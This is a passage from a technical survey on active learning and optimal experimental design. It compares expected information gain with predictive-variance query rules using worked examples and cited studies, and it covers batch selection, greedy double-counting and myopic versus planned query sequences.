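2. Suppose that the investigator moves a small share of the queries to some input z, taking it proportionally from all the others. By the matrix determinant lemma, ln det M changes at the rate zᵀM⁻¹z − d.
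3. At a D-optimal design no such move can raise ln det M, so zᵀM⁻¹z is at most d everywhere. By step 1 the largest value is then exactly d, the lowest possible, and the design is G-optimal.
4. In the other direction, a G-optimal design also has a largest value of d, so no small move raises ln det M. Because ln det M is a concave function, no large move can raise it either, and the design is D-optimal.

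The simplest test is a straight line with an intercept and a slope, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and z = (1, x). With half the queries at each end, M is the identity matrix and zᵀM⁻¹z = 1 + x². This reaches its maximum of 2 at the two ends, which equals the number of weights, so the design is optimal in both senses. The table compares it with two alternatives, with prediction variances in units of σ²/t.

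| Design | det M | Variance at x = 0 | Variance at x = ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A third each at −1, 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Evenly spread over the interval | 0.33 | 1 | 4 |

Evenly spread queries need twice as many trials to match the best design's worst-case prediction. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) points out that the theorem also gives a practical check on any proposed design. For the evenly spread design, the variance is 1 + 3x², which exceeds 2 wherever x is more than 0.58 from the centre, so moving queries to those inputs would improve the design.

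*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (Pronzato, 2008) gives a weighing example that shows how large the difference can be. An experimenter estimates the weights of eight objects using a two-pan balance with error variance σ². Weighing each object once by itself gives each estimate a variance of σ². Eight weighings with all the objects on the balance, in suitably different arrangements, reduce the variance to σ²/8, which would take 64 weighings one object at a time. In the better design M is again the identity, and zᵀM⁻¹z is the number of objects on the balance, which is at most 8, as the theorem requires. Pronzato adds that the advantage would be smaller if the error grew with the load, violating the constant-noise condition.

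Repeatedly querying the input with the largest predictive variance, an algorithm that Pronzato attributes to Wynn, makes the shares of queries at each input converge to a D-optimal design. For the straight line with V = I at the start, the first query goes to one end and the second to the other, and the queries continue to divide equally between the ends. Convergence can be slow in more complicated problems because an early query at a poor input stays in the design, and its share shrinks only as more queries are added.

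### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns proportions over many queries. The single query that gives the most information may not be the one that most reduces the largest model variance. In the straight-line example, with V = I at the start and one query already made at each end, the model variance is σ²(1 + x²)/3, which is highest at the ends, at 0.67σ². Both selection rules therefore choose an end for the third query, where the gain is 0.26 nats, compared with 0.14 at the centre. But a query at x = 1 leaves the variance at x = −1 unchanged, so the maximum stays at 0.67σ². A query at the centre reduces the maximum most, lowering the variance at both ends to 0.58σ².

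The theorem also leaves out the prior. With the prior used here, V⁻¹ is I + tM, so the prior matters a good deal after 5 queries and very little after 500. *Optimal experimental design* reports related theorems for designs with a prior. The survey also notes that an investigator must round the ideal shares to get whole numbers of queries.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the surrogate has the right form. The best design for a straight line queries only the two ends, so it cannot reveal that the black box follows a curve. Pronzato warns that optimal designs tend to repeat the same few inputs and leave errors in the model undetected. A flexible surrogate such as a Gaussian process needs queries spread over the whole region to predict accurately.

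## When do information gain and predictive variance disagree?

Predictive variance is the sum of the model variance and the observation noise, whereas expected information gain depends on their ratio. The two rules can therefore rank candidates differently when some inputs have noisier answers than others. They can also differ when the answer is yes or no, when the investigator is also learning hyperparameters, or when each query returns several numbers.

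### Noise that depends on the input

The LIME-style surrogates of Slack and colleagues and of Chugh and colleagues have noise variance σ²/π(z), which grows with distance from the input being explained.

The ratio of model variance to noise variance is then π(z)zᵀVz, which gives the gain stated earlier:

EIG(z) = ½ ln(1 + π(z)zᵀVz).

The logarithm is increasing, so the best query is the one with the largest π(z)zᵀVz, as Chugh and colleagues state in their Theorem 1. Their method, EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), uses this rule to select queries. In their supplement, they describe the rule as maximising the predictive variance, but π(z)zᵀVz is the model variance divided by the noise variance.

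BayesLIME, the Bayesian version of LIME that Slack and colleagues proposed, scores a candidate by

(zᵀVz + 1)s² × N/(N − 2),

where N is the number of answers so far and s² is the current estimate of σ². The weights of past queries affect this score through V and s², but the weight of the candidate does not appear. In the derivation, Slack and colleagues give the new answer a noise variance of σ², although their own model would make it σ²/π(z). Chugh and colleagues object that BayesLIME therefore takes no account of how far a candidate is from the input being explained.

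For example, suppose a near candidate has zᵀVz = 0.5 and π = 0.9, and a far one has zᵀVz = 2 and π = 0.1, with variances in units of σ².

| Score | Near candidate | Far candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| Model variance, zᵀVz | 0.5 | 2 |
| BayesLIME's score, zᵀVz + 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Full predictive variance, zᵀVz + 1/π(z) | 1.61 | 12 |

The near candidate ranks first only under information gain. Restoring the missing weight to the predictive variance makes the ranking worse, because the far candidate's large noise then raises its score. Ranking by model variance alone doesn't fix the problem either, because it ignores the noise.

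EAGLE and BayesLIME differ most when the candidate pool extends far from the input being explained. Suppose the features measure differences from that input, and π(z) = exp(−r²/w²), where r is the length of z and w is a width the investigator sets. For any fixed direction, zᵀVz is proportional to r², so EAGLE's score is proportional to r² exp(−r²/w²). This score is largest at r = w, whatever V is, and is about 330 times smaller at r = 3w. BayesLIME's score keeps growing with r, so its top candidates tend to be at the edge of the pool.

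However, BayesLIME draws queries at random instead of taking the top candidates, with probabilities proportional to exp(variance/τ), where τ is a temperature. With s² = 1 and τ = 1, the far candidate in the table is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as the near one. If s² is 0.01, as it might be when the surrogate fits the black box's probabilities to within about 0.1, the far candidate is only 1.5% more likely at the same temperature, and the draw is close to uniform. Information gain does not have this problem, because rescaling the answers leaves it unchanged.

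The argument for EAGLE's rule depends on the weights π(z), which are a modelling choice. For a classifier without randomness, they only reflect the investigator's belief that a straight line fits badly at a distance. If the black box were close to linear over a wide region, π should be near 1 for both candidates, and the far one would have the larger gain (0.55 nats versus 0.20). But both methods already use the weights to fit the surrogate, and there seems little reason to trust them for fitting but ignore them when choosing queries.

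The same issue comes up with surrogates that learn the noise level from data. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) tested a type of neural network that learns from synthetic datasets how to make Bayesian predictions. On five regression datasets, the models started with 1,024 labelled points and added another 1,024, one at a time, from a pool of 5,000. Some chose points by model variance and others by total predictive variance. Choosing by model variance helped most when the noise was large compared with the signal, and less on smooth functions with little noise.

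*CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric data, points out that avoiding noisy inputs entirely would also be a mistake. Information gain can still favor a noisy input. If zᵀVz at the far candidate were 10 instead of 2, its gain would be 0.35 nats, making it the better query despite its noise. The paper also cautions that a surrogate's estimate of its own model variance is less reliable where it predicts a lot of noise.

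### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose a query is one robot trial and the answer is whether it succeeds. If the probability of success is p, the variance of the answer is p(1 − p), so the noise depends on p and is largest at p = 0.5. The table shows three candidates under two equally likely settings of the surrogate's parameters.

| Success probability under the two settings | Overall probability | Variance of the answer | Gain (nats) |
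|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.368 |
| 5% and 75% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.293 |

The first trial's two outcomes each have a 50% probability whichever setting is right, so its result gives no information about the setting. The variance rule still ranks it equal to the second trial and above the third. Ranking by the entropy of the answer instead gives the same order, because entropy is also highest at 50%.

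The variance also splits into two parts here. The noise is the average of p(1 − p) over the settings, and the model variance is the variance of p between the settings. The noise is 0.09 and the model variance 0.16 for the 10% and 90% trial, compared with 0.25 and 0 for the coin toss. Model variance alone would rank these three trials correctly, but it is not always enough. Settings that predict 0% and 20% have the same model variance as settings that predict 40% and 60%, yet the gain is 0.075 nats for the first pair and 0.020 for the second, because there is less noise near 0%.

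Houlsby and colleagues studied this with a Gaussian process classifier, in which an unknown function f(z) determines the probability of a yes. On the decision boundary, where the posterior mean of f is zero, the predicted probability is 50% however uncertain f is, and both variance and entropy are at their maximum. The gain, by their approximation, is

ln 2 × (1 − C/√(v + C²)),

where v is the posterior variance of f(z) and C² is about 1.09. It is 0.03 nats at v = 0.1, 0.19 at v = 1 and 0.47 at v = 9. A rule based on variance or entropy cannot tell these boundary points apart.

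They then compared nine selection rules on three artificial datasets with two input dimensions.

- "Block in the middle" has a block of noisy points on the decision boundary. Maximum entropy sampling did poorly because it ignores what the surrogate has learned about the noise.
- "Block in the corner" has a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, which a good rule should avoid.
- "Checkerboard" has several separate islands of each class and no noise. Maximum entropy sampling is equivalent to information gain here, because each parameter setting predicts the labels with near certainty and there is no noise term to subtract.

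Query by committee, which draws several parameter settings and picks the input on which their votes are most evenly split, also did poorly on the noisy block. A vote ignores how confident each setting is, so two settings that predict 49% and 51% split the vote evenly, even though the information gain from the query is only 0.0002 nats.

Houlsby and colleagues found that maximum entropy sampling did as well as information gain on many of their real datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Across all the classification datasets, however, information gain needed fewer labels on average than any other rule to reach 97.5% of the accuracy obtained from the whole pool. Maximum entropy sampling can therefore do worse than information gain, but how much worse depends on how noisy the labels are.

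*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compared choosing images by model uncertainty with choosing them by entropy on ImageNet-64, a set of small photographs, in a setting where the model uncertainty about each image was known exactly. Choosing by model uncertainty gave an accuracy gain 1.6 times as large with the same number of labels, and it needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy partway through training. An investigator with an ordinary black box has only an estimate of model uncertainty, so the advantage would probably be smaller.

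### Information about only some of the parameters

The two rules can disagree even for a linear surrogate with constant noise, if the investigator cares about only some of the weights. Suppose the surrogate has two features and V = I, and the investigator wants to know how much the newsgroup classifier relies on "Host", whose weight is φ₁. The other weight, φ₂, is then a nuisance parameter, which affects the answers but doesn't interest the investigator.

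| Candidate z | Predictive variance | Gain about both weights (nats) | Gain about φ₁ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2σ² | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| (1, 1) | 3σ² | 0.549 | 0.203 |

The query at (1, 1) gives more information in total, but some of that information is about φ₂. It measures the sum of the two weights, so uncertainty about φ₂ acts as extra noise in the measurement of φ₁, whereas the query at (1, 0) measures φ₁ directly.

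Houlsby and colleagues give the general formula. With φ₊ for the parameters of interest and φ₋ for the nuisance parameters, the gain is

H[y | z] − E( H[y | z, φ₊] ).

The second term is the entropy of the answer when only φ₊ is known, with φ₋ averaged out. In the table, the answer at (1, 1) has variance 2σ² once φ₁ is known, so the gain is ½ ln(3/2).

For a Gaussian process, the choice is usually between the function and the hyperparameters, and the total gain is the sum of two parts:

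gain about both = gain about the hyperparameters + average gain about the function once the hyperparameters are known.

Suppose the noise variance is 0.25, the prior variance of the function is 1, and two length scales are equally likely. Far from all past queries, both length scales predict an answer with mean 0 and variance 1.25. Between two past queries, both predict an answer with variance 0.4, but the predicted means are two standard deviations apart.

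| Candidate | Predictive variance | Gain about length scale | Gain about function | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from past queries | 1.25 | 0 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Between two past queries | 0.80 | 0.337 | 0.235 | 0.572 |

Predictive variance and total gain are both highest at the far candidate. An investigator who wants to learn the length scale should choose the other candidate, because the model's answer at the far one has the same distribution under either length scale.

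*Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (Garnett, Osborne and Hennig, 2013) describes the same contrast. Information gain about the hyperparameters is high where a small change in their values would shift the posterior mean and covariance a lot compared with the variance of the function. The variance rule depends only on the uncertainty at a single point.

Software libraries compute different information gains, so users need to check which one they are getting. In BoTorch, a widely used library for choosing experiments with Gaussian processes, the function named after BALD computes the gain about the hyperparameters. In laplax, the formula for MacKay's total information gain gives the gain about the network's parameters. Swapping one for the other could lead to very different queries.

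### Does learning the hyperparameters help?

In *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, Riis, Antunes and colleagues (2022) compared five rules for choosing queries on six simulators with one to six inputs. Each run started with three queries and added one at a time. They drew 1,500 sets of hyperparameters from the posterior instead of fitting a single set. To do this they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from distributions that have no simple formula. With so little data, the draws tend to split between the rough, low-noise fit and the smooth, high-noise fit described earlier.

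The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary variance rule across the six simulators. A negative number means the rule did worse than this baseline. Prediction error is the root mean square error, and model fit is the negative log marginal likelihood, a measure of how badly the surrogate explains its data. Both are measured as the area under the curve over the whole run.

| Rule | Ranks candidates by | Improvement in prediction error | Improvement in model fit |
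|---|---|---|---|
| ALM (baseline) | Predictive variance under one setting | 0% | 0% |
| B-ALM | Average predictive variance over the draws | 5.0% | 16.1% |
| BALD | Gain about the hyperparameters | −48.6% | −8.0% |
| B-QBC | Variance of the predicted mean between draws | 9.2% | 41.3% |
| QB-MGP | B-ALM score plus B-QBC score | 12.0% | 29.3% |

Information gain about the hyperparameters performed worst overall, and Riis and colleagues suggest that it may not suit Gaussian process regression. But its results varied a lot by simulator. Its prediction error was 133% higher than the baseline's on one and about 4% higher on another, and on a third it had the best model fit of all five rules.

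QB-MGP, which performed best on prediction error, is also a variance rule. The average variance over the draws plus the variance of their means is exactly the predictive variance of the whole mixture. So on these simulators, including uncertainty about the hyperparameters in the predictive variance helped prediction, rather than targeting the hyperparameters themselves.

Riis and colleagues added a seventh simulator, based on measurements from motorcycle crash tests. Its noise depends on the input, but they fitted it with a surrogate that assumes constant noise. B-QBC did poorly because the uneven noise made the draws disagree in the middle of the input range, so it kept querying there. QB-MGP did well because its other term, the average predictive variance, spread the queries out.

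Later work tries to keep the benefit of learning hyperparameters without these failures. In *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning*, Hvarfner, Hutter and colleagues (2023) showed that BALD and B-QBC both average a distance between the prediction under each hyperparameter setting and the overall prediction. BALD uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the information gain, and B-QBC uses the squared difference between the means. B-QBC therefore misses any disagreement that doesn't affect the means, such as disagreement about the noise level. They proposed other distances between whole distributions, which outperformed earlier rules on several test functions. In one of their illustrations, the settings disagree strongly about the noise, and their rule repeats an earlier query, which helps identify the right setting. The variance rule rarely repeats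 a query, because the earlier one has already lowered the variance there.

Drawing hyperparameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo in every round is slow. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity*, replaced the draws with a small set of Gaussian processes, each with a different kernel, and weighted each one by how well it explained the data. Their rule queries the input where the Gaussian processes' predictions differ most. The method was up to 27 times faster than rules that rely on sampling, and its predictions were better calibrated. It treats the type of kernel as uncertain but fits a single value for each kernel's length scale.

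Learning the hyperparameters matters most at the start, when there are few data. Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, observed that rules based only on information gain about the hyperparameters tend to line queries up along particular axes, to learn how quickly the function varies in each direction, or to repeat queries, to measure the noise. Either can leave large regions unexplored. Their method, HIPE, adds the gain about the hyperparameters to the gain about the answer at a random test input. With equal weights, the sum ranks queries by their joint information about both. But hyperparameter information is not always useful for prediction, so they multiply the hyperparameter term by a factor β, the average information the hyperparameters provide about the answer at a test input.

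In tests of HIPE with four batches of 16 queries on noisy functions, BALD gave well-calibrated uncertainty but had larger prediction errors, because it covered the input space poorly. A rule that minimises the average variance over the input space had small errors but poorer calibration. HIPE was the only method that consistently ranked in the top two on both measures. Riis and colleagues also found that BALD did badly on prediction error. The two studies differ on whether BALD produces a good probabilistic fit, but they used different functions, batch sizes and measures of fit.

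### Several outputs

If a query returns several numbers, an investigator can extend the variance rule by adding up their variances. Information gain uses a determinant instead. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the outputs due to model uncertainty, and suppose that each output has independent noise of variance σ². The joint distribution of the outputs has covariance Σ + σ²I when the parameters are unknown and σ²I when they are known, so the gain is

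½ ln det(I + Σ/σ²).

For example, suppose two operators independently score the same robot trial. Both scores measure the same underlying quantity, so they are fully correlated apart from the operators' errors. Another trial returns two unrelated measurements. With σ² = 1, the values of the two criteria for each trial are as follows.

| Trial | Model variance of each output | Sum of model variances | Gain (nats) |
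|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully correlated outputs | 1 | 2 | 0.549 |
| Two independent outputs | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.642 |

Adding the noise variances would add 2 to both sums and leave their order unchanged. The sum is larger for the correlated trial because it counts the shared quantity twice, while the determinant accounts for the overlap. Σ has eigenvalues 2 and 0 in the correlated case, and two eigenvalues of 0.9 in the independent case. The gain is the sum of ½ ln(1 + λ/σ²) over the eigenvalues λ. Because the logarithm flattens out as λ grows, the two moderate eigenvalues give a larger gain than the single large one.

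The two rules agree when the noise is large, because the information gain is then nearly proportional to the sum of the model variances. In this example, they agree once the noise variance σ² exceeds about 4, when even two measurements of the same quantity leave much uncertainty about it.

A sum of variances also depends on the units of the outputs. If one output is the duration of a trial, recording it in seconds instead of minutes multiplies its variance by 3,600, and that output may then determine every choice of query. The information gain doesn't change, because the noise variance grows by the same factor.

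Information gain and predictive variance can also disagree when noise is correlated across outputs. Suppose two outputs each have a model variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and their model uncertainties are independent. The total predictive variance is 4 whether or not the noise is correlated. But the information gain rises from 0.69 nats with independent noise to 1.41 nats with a noise correlation of 0.9, because most of the correlated noise cancels in the difference between the outputs.

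*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) handles several outputs with input-dependent noise. Its surrogate is a neural network with a small add-on network that takes a random index as an extra input, and each index value gives a different plausible prediction. A separate part of the network predicts each output's noise. The information term is the mutual information between the index and all the outputs jointly, so it excludes spread caused by noise.

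BoTorch requires the user to reduce a model with several outputs to a single output before computing the gain. This reduction can change which query is best. If the investigator in the table above adds the two outputs, the information gain about the function stays at 0.549 nats for the correlated trial but falls from 0.642 to 0.321 nats for the independent trial, because the sum no longer shows which of the two quantities was high.

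## How does choosing a batch differ from choosing one query at a time?

An investigator chooses every query in a batch before seeing any of the answers, so several queries may measure nearly the same thing, and no answer can guide the choice of another query. Scoring the batch as a whole avoids most of the overlap. Choosing without the answers does no harm with the linear surrogate, but it makes the choices much worse with some other surrogates.

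### Joint information gain

The joint information gain of a batch is the expected fall in the entropy of the surrogate parameters from all its answers together. For the linear surrogate, let Z now hold only the k new queries, one per row. The batch adds ZᵀZ to V⁻¹, so by the same steps as for a single query the gain is ½ ln( det V × det(V⁻¹ + ZᵀZ) ). Let V½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is V. Splitting det V into two factors of det V½ and placing one on each side gives

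joint gain = ½ ln det(I + V½ZᵀZV½).

This matrix has one row per weight. The k × k matrix I + ZVZᵀ has the same determinant and is smaller when the batch has fewer queries than the surrogate has weights. The entry of ZVZᵀ in row i and column j is zᵢᵀVzⱼ, the covariance between the surrogate's predictions at queries i and j in units of σ². If K is the matrix of these covariances, the gain is

joint gain = ½ ln det(I + K/σ²).

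*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gives this formula for a Gaussian process. If the investigator has already made some queries, K holds the posterior covariances.

### Why adding up separate scores double-counts

The chain rule for information splits the joint gain into single gains:

gain of the batch = gain of z₁ + gain of z₂ after z₁ + gain of z₃ after z₁ and z₂ + …

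For the linear surrogate, each term in the batch's information gain is ½ ln(1 + zᵀVz), with V updated for the earlier picks. Top-k selection skips these updates and adds up gains computed from the starting V.

The three earlier candidates, a = (1, 0), b = (0.9, 0.1) and c = (0, 0.8), show the effect when V = I.

| Batch | Sum of separate gains (nats) | Joint gain (nats) | Overlap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
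| {a, b} | 0.646 | 0.520 | 0.126 |
| {a, c} | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 0.547 | 0.546 | 0.001 |

Top-2 selection takes a and b, which have the highest individual scores, and gains 0.520 nats. Greedy selection also takes a first, but then updates V to the matrix with diagonal entries 0.5 and 1. This lowers zᵀVz for b from 0.82 to 0.415 and leaves it at 0.64 for c, so greedy selection picks c second and gains 0.594 nats in total. A batch's gain doesn't depend on the order of its queries. For a and b, the terms are 0.347 + 0.174 with a first and 0.299 + 0.221 with b first, and both total 0.520 up to rounding.

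For a pair of Gaussian answers, the overlap is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two predicted answers. The overlap between a and b is 0.47 nats. The loss grows with the size of the batch. If the pool contained ten copies of a and ten of c, top-10 selection would take all ten copies of a. Their separate scores total 3.47 nats, but the batch gains only 1.20. Five copies each of a and c would gain 1.61.

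Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, found this problem with neural networks that classify images. They made three slightly noisy copies of every image in the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and acquired labels ten at a time. Taking the ten images with the highest BALD scores did worse than choosing images at random, while greedy selection by joint gain still worked well. On the ordinary MNIST images, greedy joint selection needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for top-10 selection, and performed nearly as well as choosing one image at a time. Chugh and colleagues also take the ten highest individual scores in each round.

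### When the answers are worth nothing

With a linear surrogate and a known noise variance, V does not depend on the black box's answers, so in the example c is the second pick whatever the black box returns for a. Greedy batch selection therefore picks the same queries as sequential selection, and an investigator with ten robots loses no information by running ten trials at once.

The same is true of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters, where the greedy rule doesn't depend on the answers, as Srinivas and colleagues point out.

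A cleverer adaptive strategy would not help either. An adaptive strategy ends up with some set of queries for each possible sequence of answers, and its expected gain is an average of those sets' gains. That average cannot exceed the largest of the gains, so the best fixed set does at least as well. Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, makes the same observation about the variance of the weights.

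The score that Chugh and colleagues use doesn't depend on the black box's answers either, so they could choose all 500 queries before sending the first. Their procedure still benefits from rounds, because V changes only between rounds and top-10 selection ignores overlap among the queries in a round. Updating V and rescoring after every pick would account for that overlap too, without waiting for the black box.

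### When the answers change the next query

With yes-or-no answers, the uncertainty left after a query depends on the answer. Suppose the newsgroup classifier has a 10% chance of depending on "Host" and, independently, a 10% chance of depending on "Posting". The probabilities of a label change are 0.9 and 0.1, as before. The investigator can make two queries, each on a different post.

| Plan | Expected gain (nats) |
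|---|---|
| Delete "Host" both times | 0.230 |
| Delete "Host" once and "Posting" once | 0.293 |
| Delete "Host", then "Host" again if the label changed, otherwise "Posting" | 0.333 |

The third plan requires seeing the first answer. If the label changed, the chance that the classifier depends on "Host" is now 50%, and a second test of that word has an expected information gain of 0.368 nats. If the label stayed the same, the expected gain from a second test is only 0.021 nats, and the investigator should test "Posting" instead.

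Choosing queries one at a time can yield much more information than fixing a batch in advance. Suppose a robot succeeds at every table height below some limit and fails above it, and there are 1,024 equally likely limits. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time halves it, so ten trials find the limit and gain 6.93 nats. A fixed batch of ten trials can only divide the range into eleven intervals, so it gains at most ln 11, or 2.40 nats. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) uses this kind of problem to show that with 2ᵏ possible thresholds, a fixed plan needs all 2ᵏ queries to be sure of finding the right one. Real success rates change gradually with height, which would probably shrink the advantage.

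Small batches keep much of the benefit of choosing one query at a time. Running three trials at once cuts the range to a quarter each round, so finding the limit takes 15 trials in five rounds, compared with 10 trials in 10 rounds when they are run one at a time. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) shows more generally that, for k queries from a pool of n, on the order of log n × log k rounds are enough to come within a constant factor of the best fully sequential policy.

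That result assumes adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which earlier answers never raise the expected benefit of a later query. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) shows that even under this condition, a fixed plan can in the worst case need more queries than an adaptive one by a factor of at least the order of n/log n to reach a given level of coverage. Information gain does not always meet the condition. In the word-deletion example, a changed label raises the expected information gain of testing "Host" again from 0.146 to 0.368 nats.

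### Learning the hyperparameters and the noise

The answers also matter when the investigator is learning a Gaussian process's hyperparameters, because they affect which length scales are plausible and so which inputs give overlapping information. Krause and Guestrin (2007), in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, studied when choosing locations adaptively does significantly better than fixing them in advance, and derived a bound on the difference.

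A simple version of such a bound follows from splitting the total gain into two parts, as before. If the hyperparameters take finitely many values, the gain about them cannot exceed their starting entropy. Once they are known, the answers no longer affect the choice of queries, so the average gain about the function cannot exceed what the best batch for each setting would give. Suppose there are two equally likely length scales and one batch is best for both. Choosing queries one at a time then adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the whole experiment, which is less than a single query far from all the others can add. Adapting can help more when different length scales call for very different batches.

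Having to estimate the noise does not always make the best choice of queries depend on earlier answers. With the conjugate prior described earlier, an unknown noise variance that is the same everywhere adds the same constant to every candidate's gain. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole experiments. The information about the noise variance depends only on the number of queries, so a fixed design provides as much of this information as an adaptive one.

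The conclusion changes if the prior variance of the weights doesn't scale with the noise. Suppose each weight has prior variance 1. After a query at a, the model variance is 0.81σ²/(1 + σ²) + 0.01 at b and still 0.64 at c. The second pick is c if the noise variance σ² is below 3.5 and b if it is above, because a very noisy first answer leaves the first weight almost as uncertain as before. Answers that help estimate the noise can therefore change the next query. This can also happen when the noise differs between inputs and the surrogate has to learn where it is high.

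### Looking more than one step ahead

Every rule so far is myopic, meaning that it scores the next query as if it were the last. Myopic rules can miss the best plan even when the information gain doesn't depend on the answers. With V = I and the candidates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), the best single query is (0.75, 0.75). Adding either of the others brings the total information gain to 0.652 nats, whereas (1, 0) and (0, 1) together give 0.693.

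Mussmann constructs a more extreme case for a rule that minimises the sum of the weights' variances instead of their entropy. There are four weights and eight candidate queries. Four queries each measure one weight, and the other four measure different combinations of all the weights, with a model variance h times the noise variance. The one-step rule picks the four single-weight queries because each gives a larger immediate reduction in the summed variance. Its final summed variance is 2.2 times that of the best set when h = 10, and about 200 times when h = 1,000. Choosing by information gain would avoid this mistake. For h = 10, the gain is 1.20 nats for each combination and 0.80 for each single-weight query, and the information from the four combinations does not overlap.

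A one-step rule cannot rank queries when no single query is informative by itself. In a Gaussian process with known signal and noise variances but an unknown length scale, the first answer has the same distribution under every length scale, so its expected information gain about the length scale is zero at every query point. Two nearby queries together do give information, because the length scale determines how similar their answers should be. Summing their separate scores therefore understates their joint gain. The double-counting argument does not apply here because it requires the answers to be independent given the parameters of interest, and they are not independent given the length scale alone.

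In that example any first query works, but in other problems only some first queries work. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) describes experiments in four simulated environments where a program tries to work out the hidden rules by choosing actions. The first action had zero expected gain in all four. Searching over sequences of actions succeeded in every environment, while the one-step rule succeeded in two. In one of the environments where the one-step rule failed, the program had to take two different actions in a particular order, and neither action was informative alone.

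### A wrong early belief

Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2015), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, describe another way a one-step rule can go wrong. They fitted two Gaussian processes with different length scales, one of which had generated the data. By chance, the first two answers raised the probability of the wrong model to about 90%. The rule that minimises expected entropy then chose a query very close to the existing ones.

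Their explanation is that evidence for the right model first makes the investigator less certain, as the changed label did in the word-deletion example. The entropy does not fall below its starting value until the probability of the right model passes 90%, and the investigator, who mistakenly favors another model, considers the answers that would raise it that far unlikely.

The MaxCE rule chooses the query that maximises the expected cross entropy between the current belief and the updated one. This is equivalent to maximising the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of the old belief from the new one, whereas expected information gain uses the divergence of the new belief from the old. MaxCE is a one-step rule, but it gives high scores to large changes of belief in either direction.

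In simulations, Kulick and colleagues had a robot work out which joints in a room, such as keys and handles, lock which others. The prior gave each joint a 70% chance of being independent. Over 50 runs, the entropy rule identified only the three independent joints, whose independence the prior already favoured. Random exploration slowly found some of the dependencies, and MaxCE did best. The entropy rule still ended with lower entropy than random exploration, so comparing the two by entropy alone would have made the entropy rule look better even though it was stuck.

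The swap does not always favour surprising answers. In the word-deletion example, it lowers the credit for a changed label from 0.511 to 0.368 nats and raises the credit for an unchanged one from 0.066 to 0.127. On medical scans where none of the three candidate models had generated the data, neither MaxCE nor the entropy rule converged quickly on one model, and predictions barely improved under either rule. Querying where the prediction was most uncertain worked much better.

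### Planning the whole sequence

The direct way to avoid short-sighted choices is to value each query by its immediate gain plus the expected gain of the best queries that could follow it. Hoang, Low and colleagues (2014) do this for Gaussian processes with unknown hyperparameters in *Nonmyopic ε-Bayes-Optimal Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*. A query that helps to identify the length scale is then valued partly for the better choices it makes possible later. Krause and Guestrin had used a separate exploration phase to learn the hyperparameters, but Hoang and colleagues object that it is unclear how long that phase should last on a fixed budget.

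An exact solution is impossible because there are infinitely many possible answers, so Hoang and colleagues sample a few answers for each candidate. The number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 100 candidates, five sampled answers to each and four queries to plan, there are 500⁴ cases, or about 60 billion. So they also developed a faster search that can be stopped at any time, and with small budgets it outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real data.

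Another approach is to plan in advance. Deep Adaptive Design, a 2021 method described in *MD-BED* (2026), trains a neural network on simulated experiments to choose queries that maximise the information from the whole sequence. Choosing a query during the real experiment then takes only one pass through the network. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, rewarding each proposed experiment for the information gained over the next several steps.

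Lejeune Herman and colleagues tested how much this kind of planning helps. They simulated experiments in which only some of many factors affect the outcome, and trained a network to find those factors. Their surrogate is linear, but it has to learn which weights are close to zero, and they show that all the benefit of adapting comes from learning this. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant factors that were found with the share of reported factors that are relevant. A perfect score is 1.

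| Factors | Queries | Best fixed plan | One-step rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 26 | 16 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

With 15 factors, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable with 10 or more queries. The trained network had an advantage only when there were clearly fewer queries than factors. With four queries, a simpler adaptive method that discards unpromising factors in stages scored higher than the network, at 0.29. A LIME-style explanation with 20 image patches and 500 queries is far outside the range where adapting helped.

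## What does the best batch cost to find, and how close do greedy methods come?

A pool of 1,000 candidates contains about 2.6 × 10²³ different batches of 10. A computer that scored a billion batches per second would need more than eight million years to find the one with the largest joint information gain. Greedy selection scores 1,000 candidates for its first pick, 999 for its second, and so on down to 991 for its tenth, or 9,955 in total. The greedy batch may not be the best one, so the investigator needs to know how far its joint information gain can fall below the maximum.

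### Why there is no quick exact method

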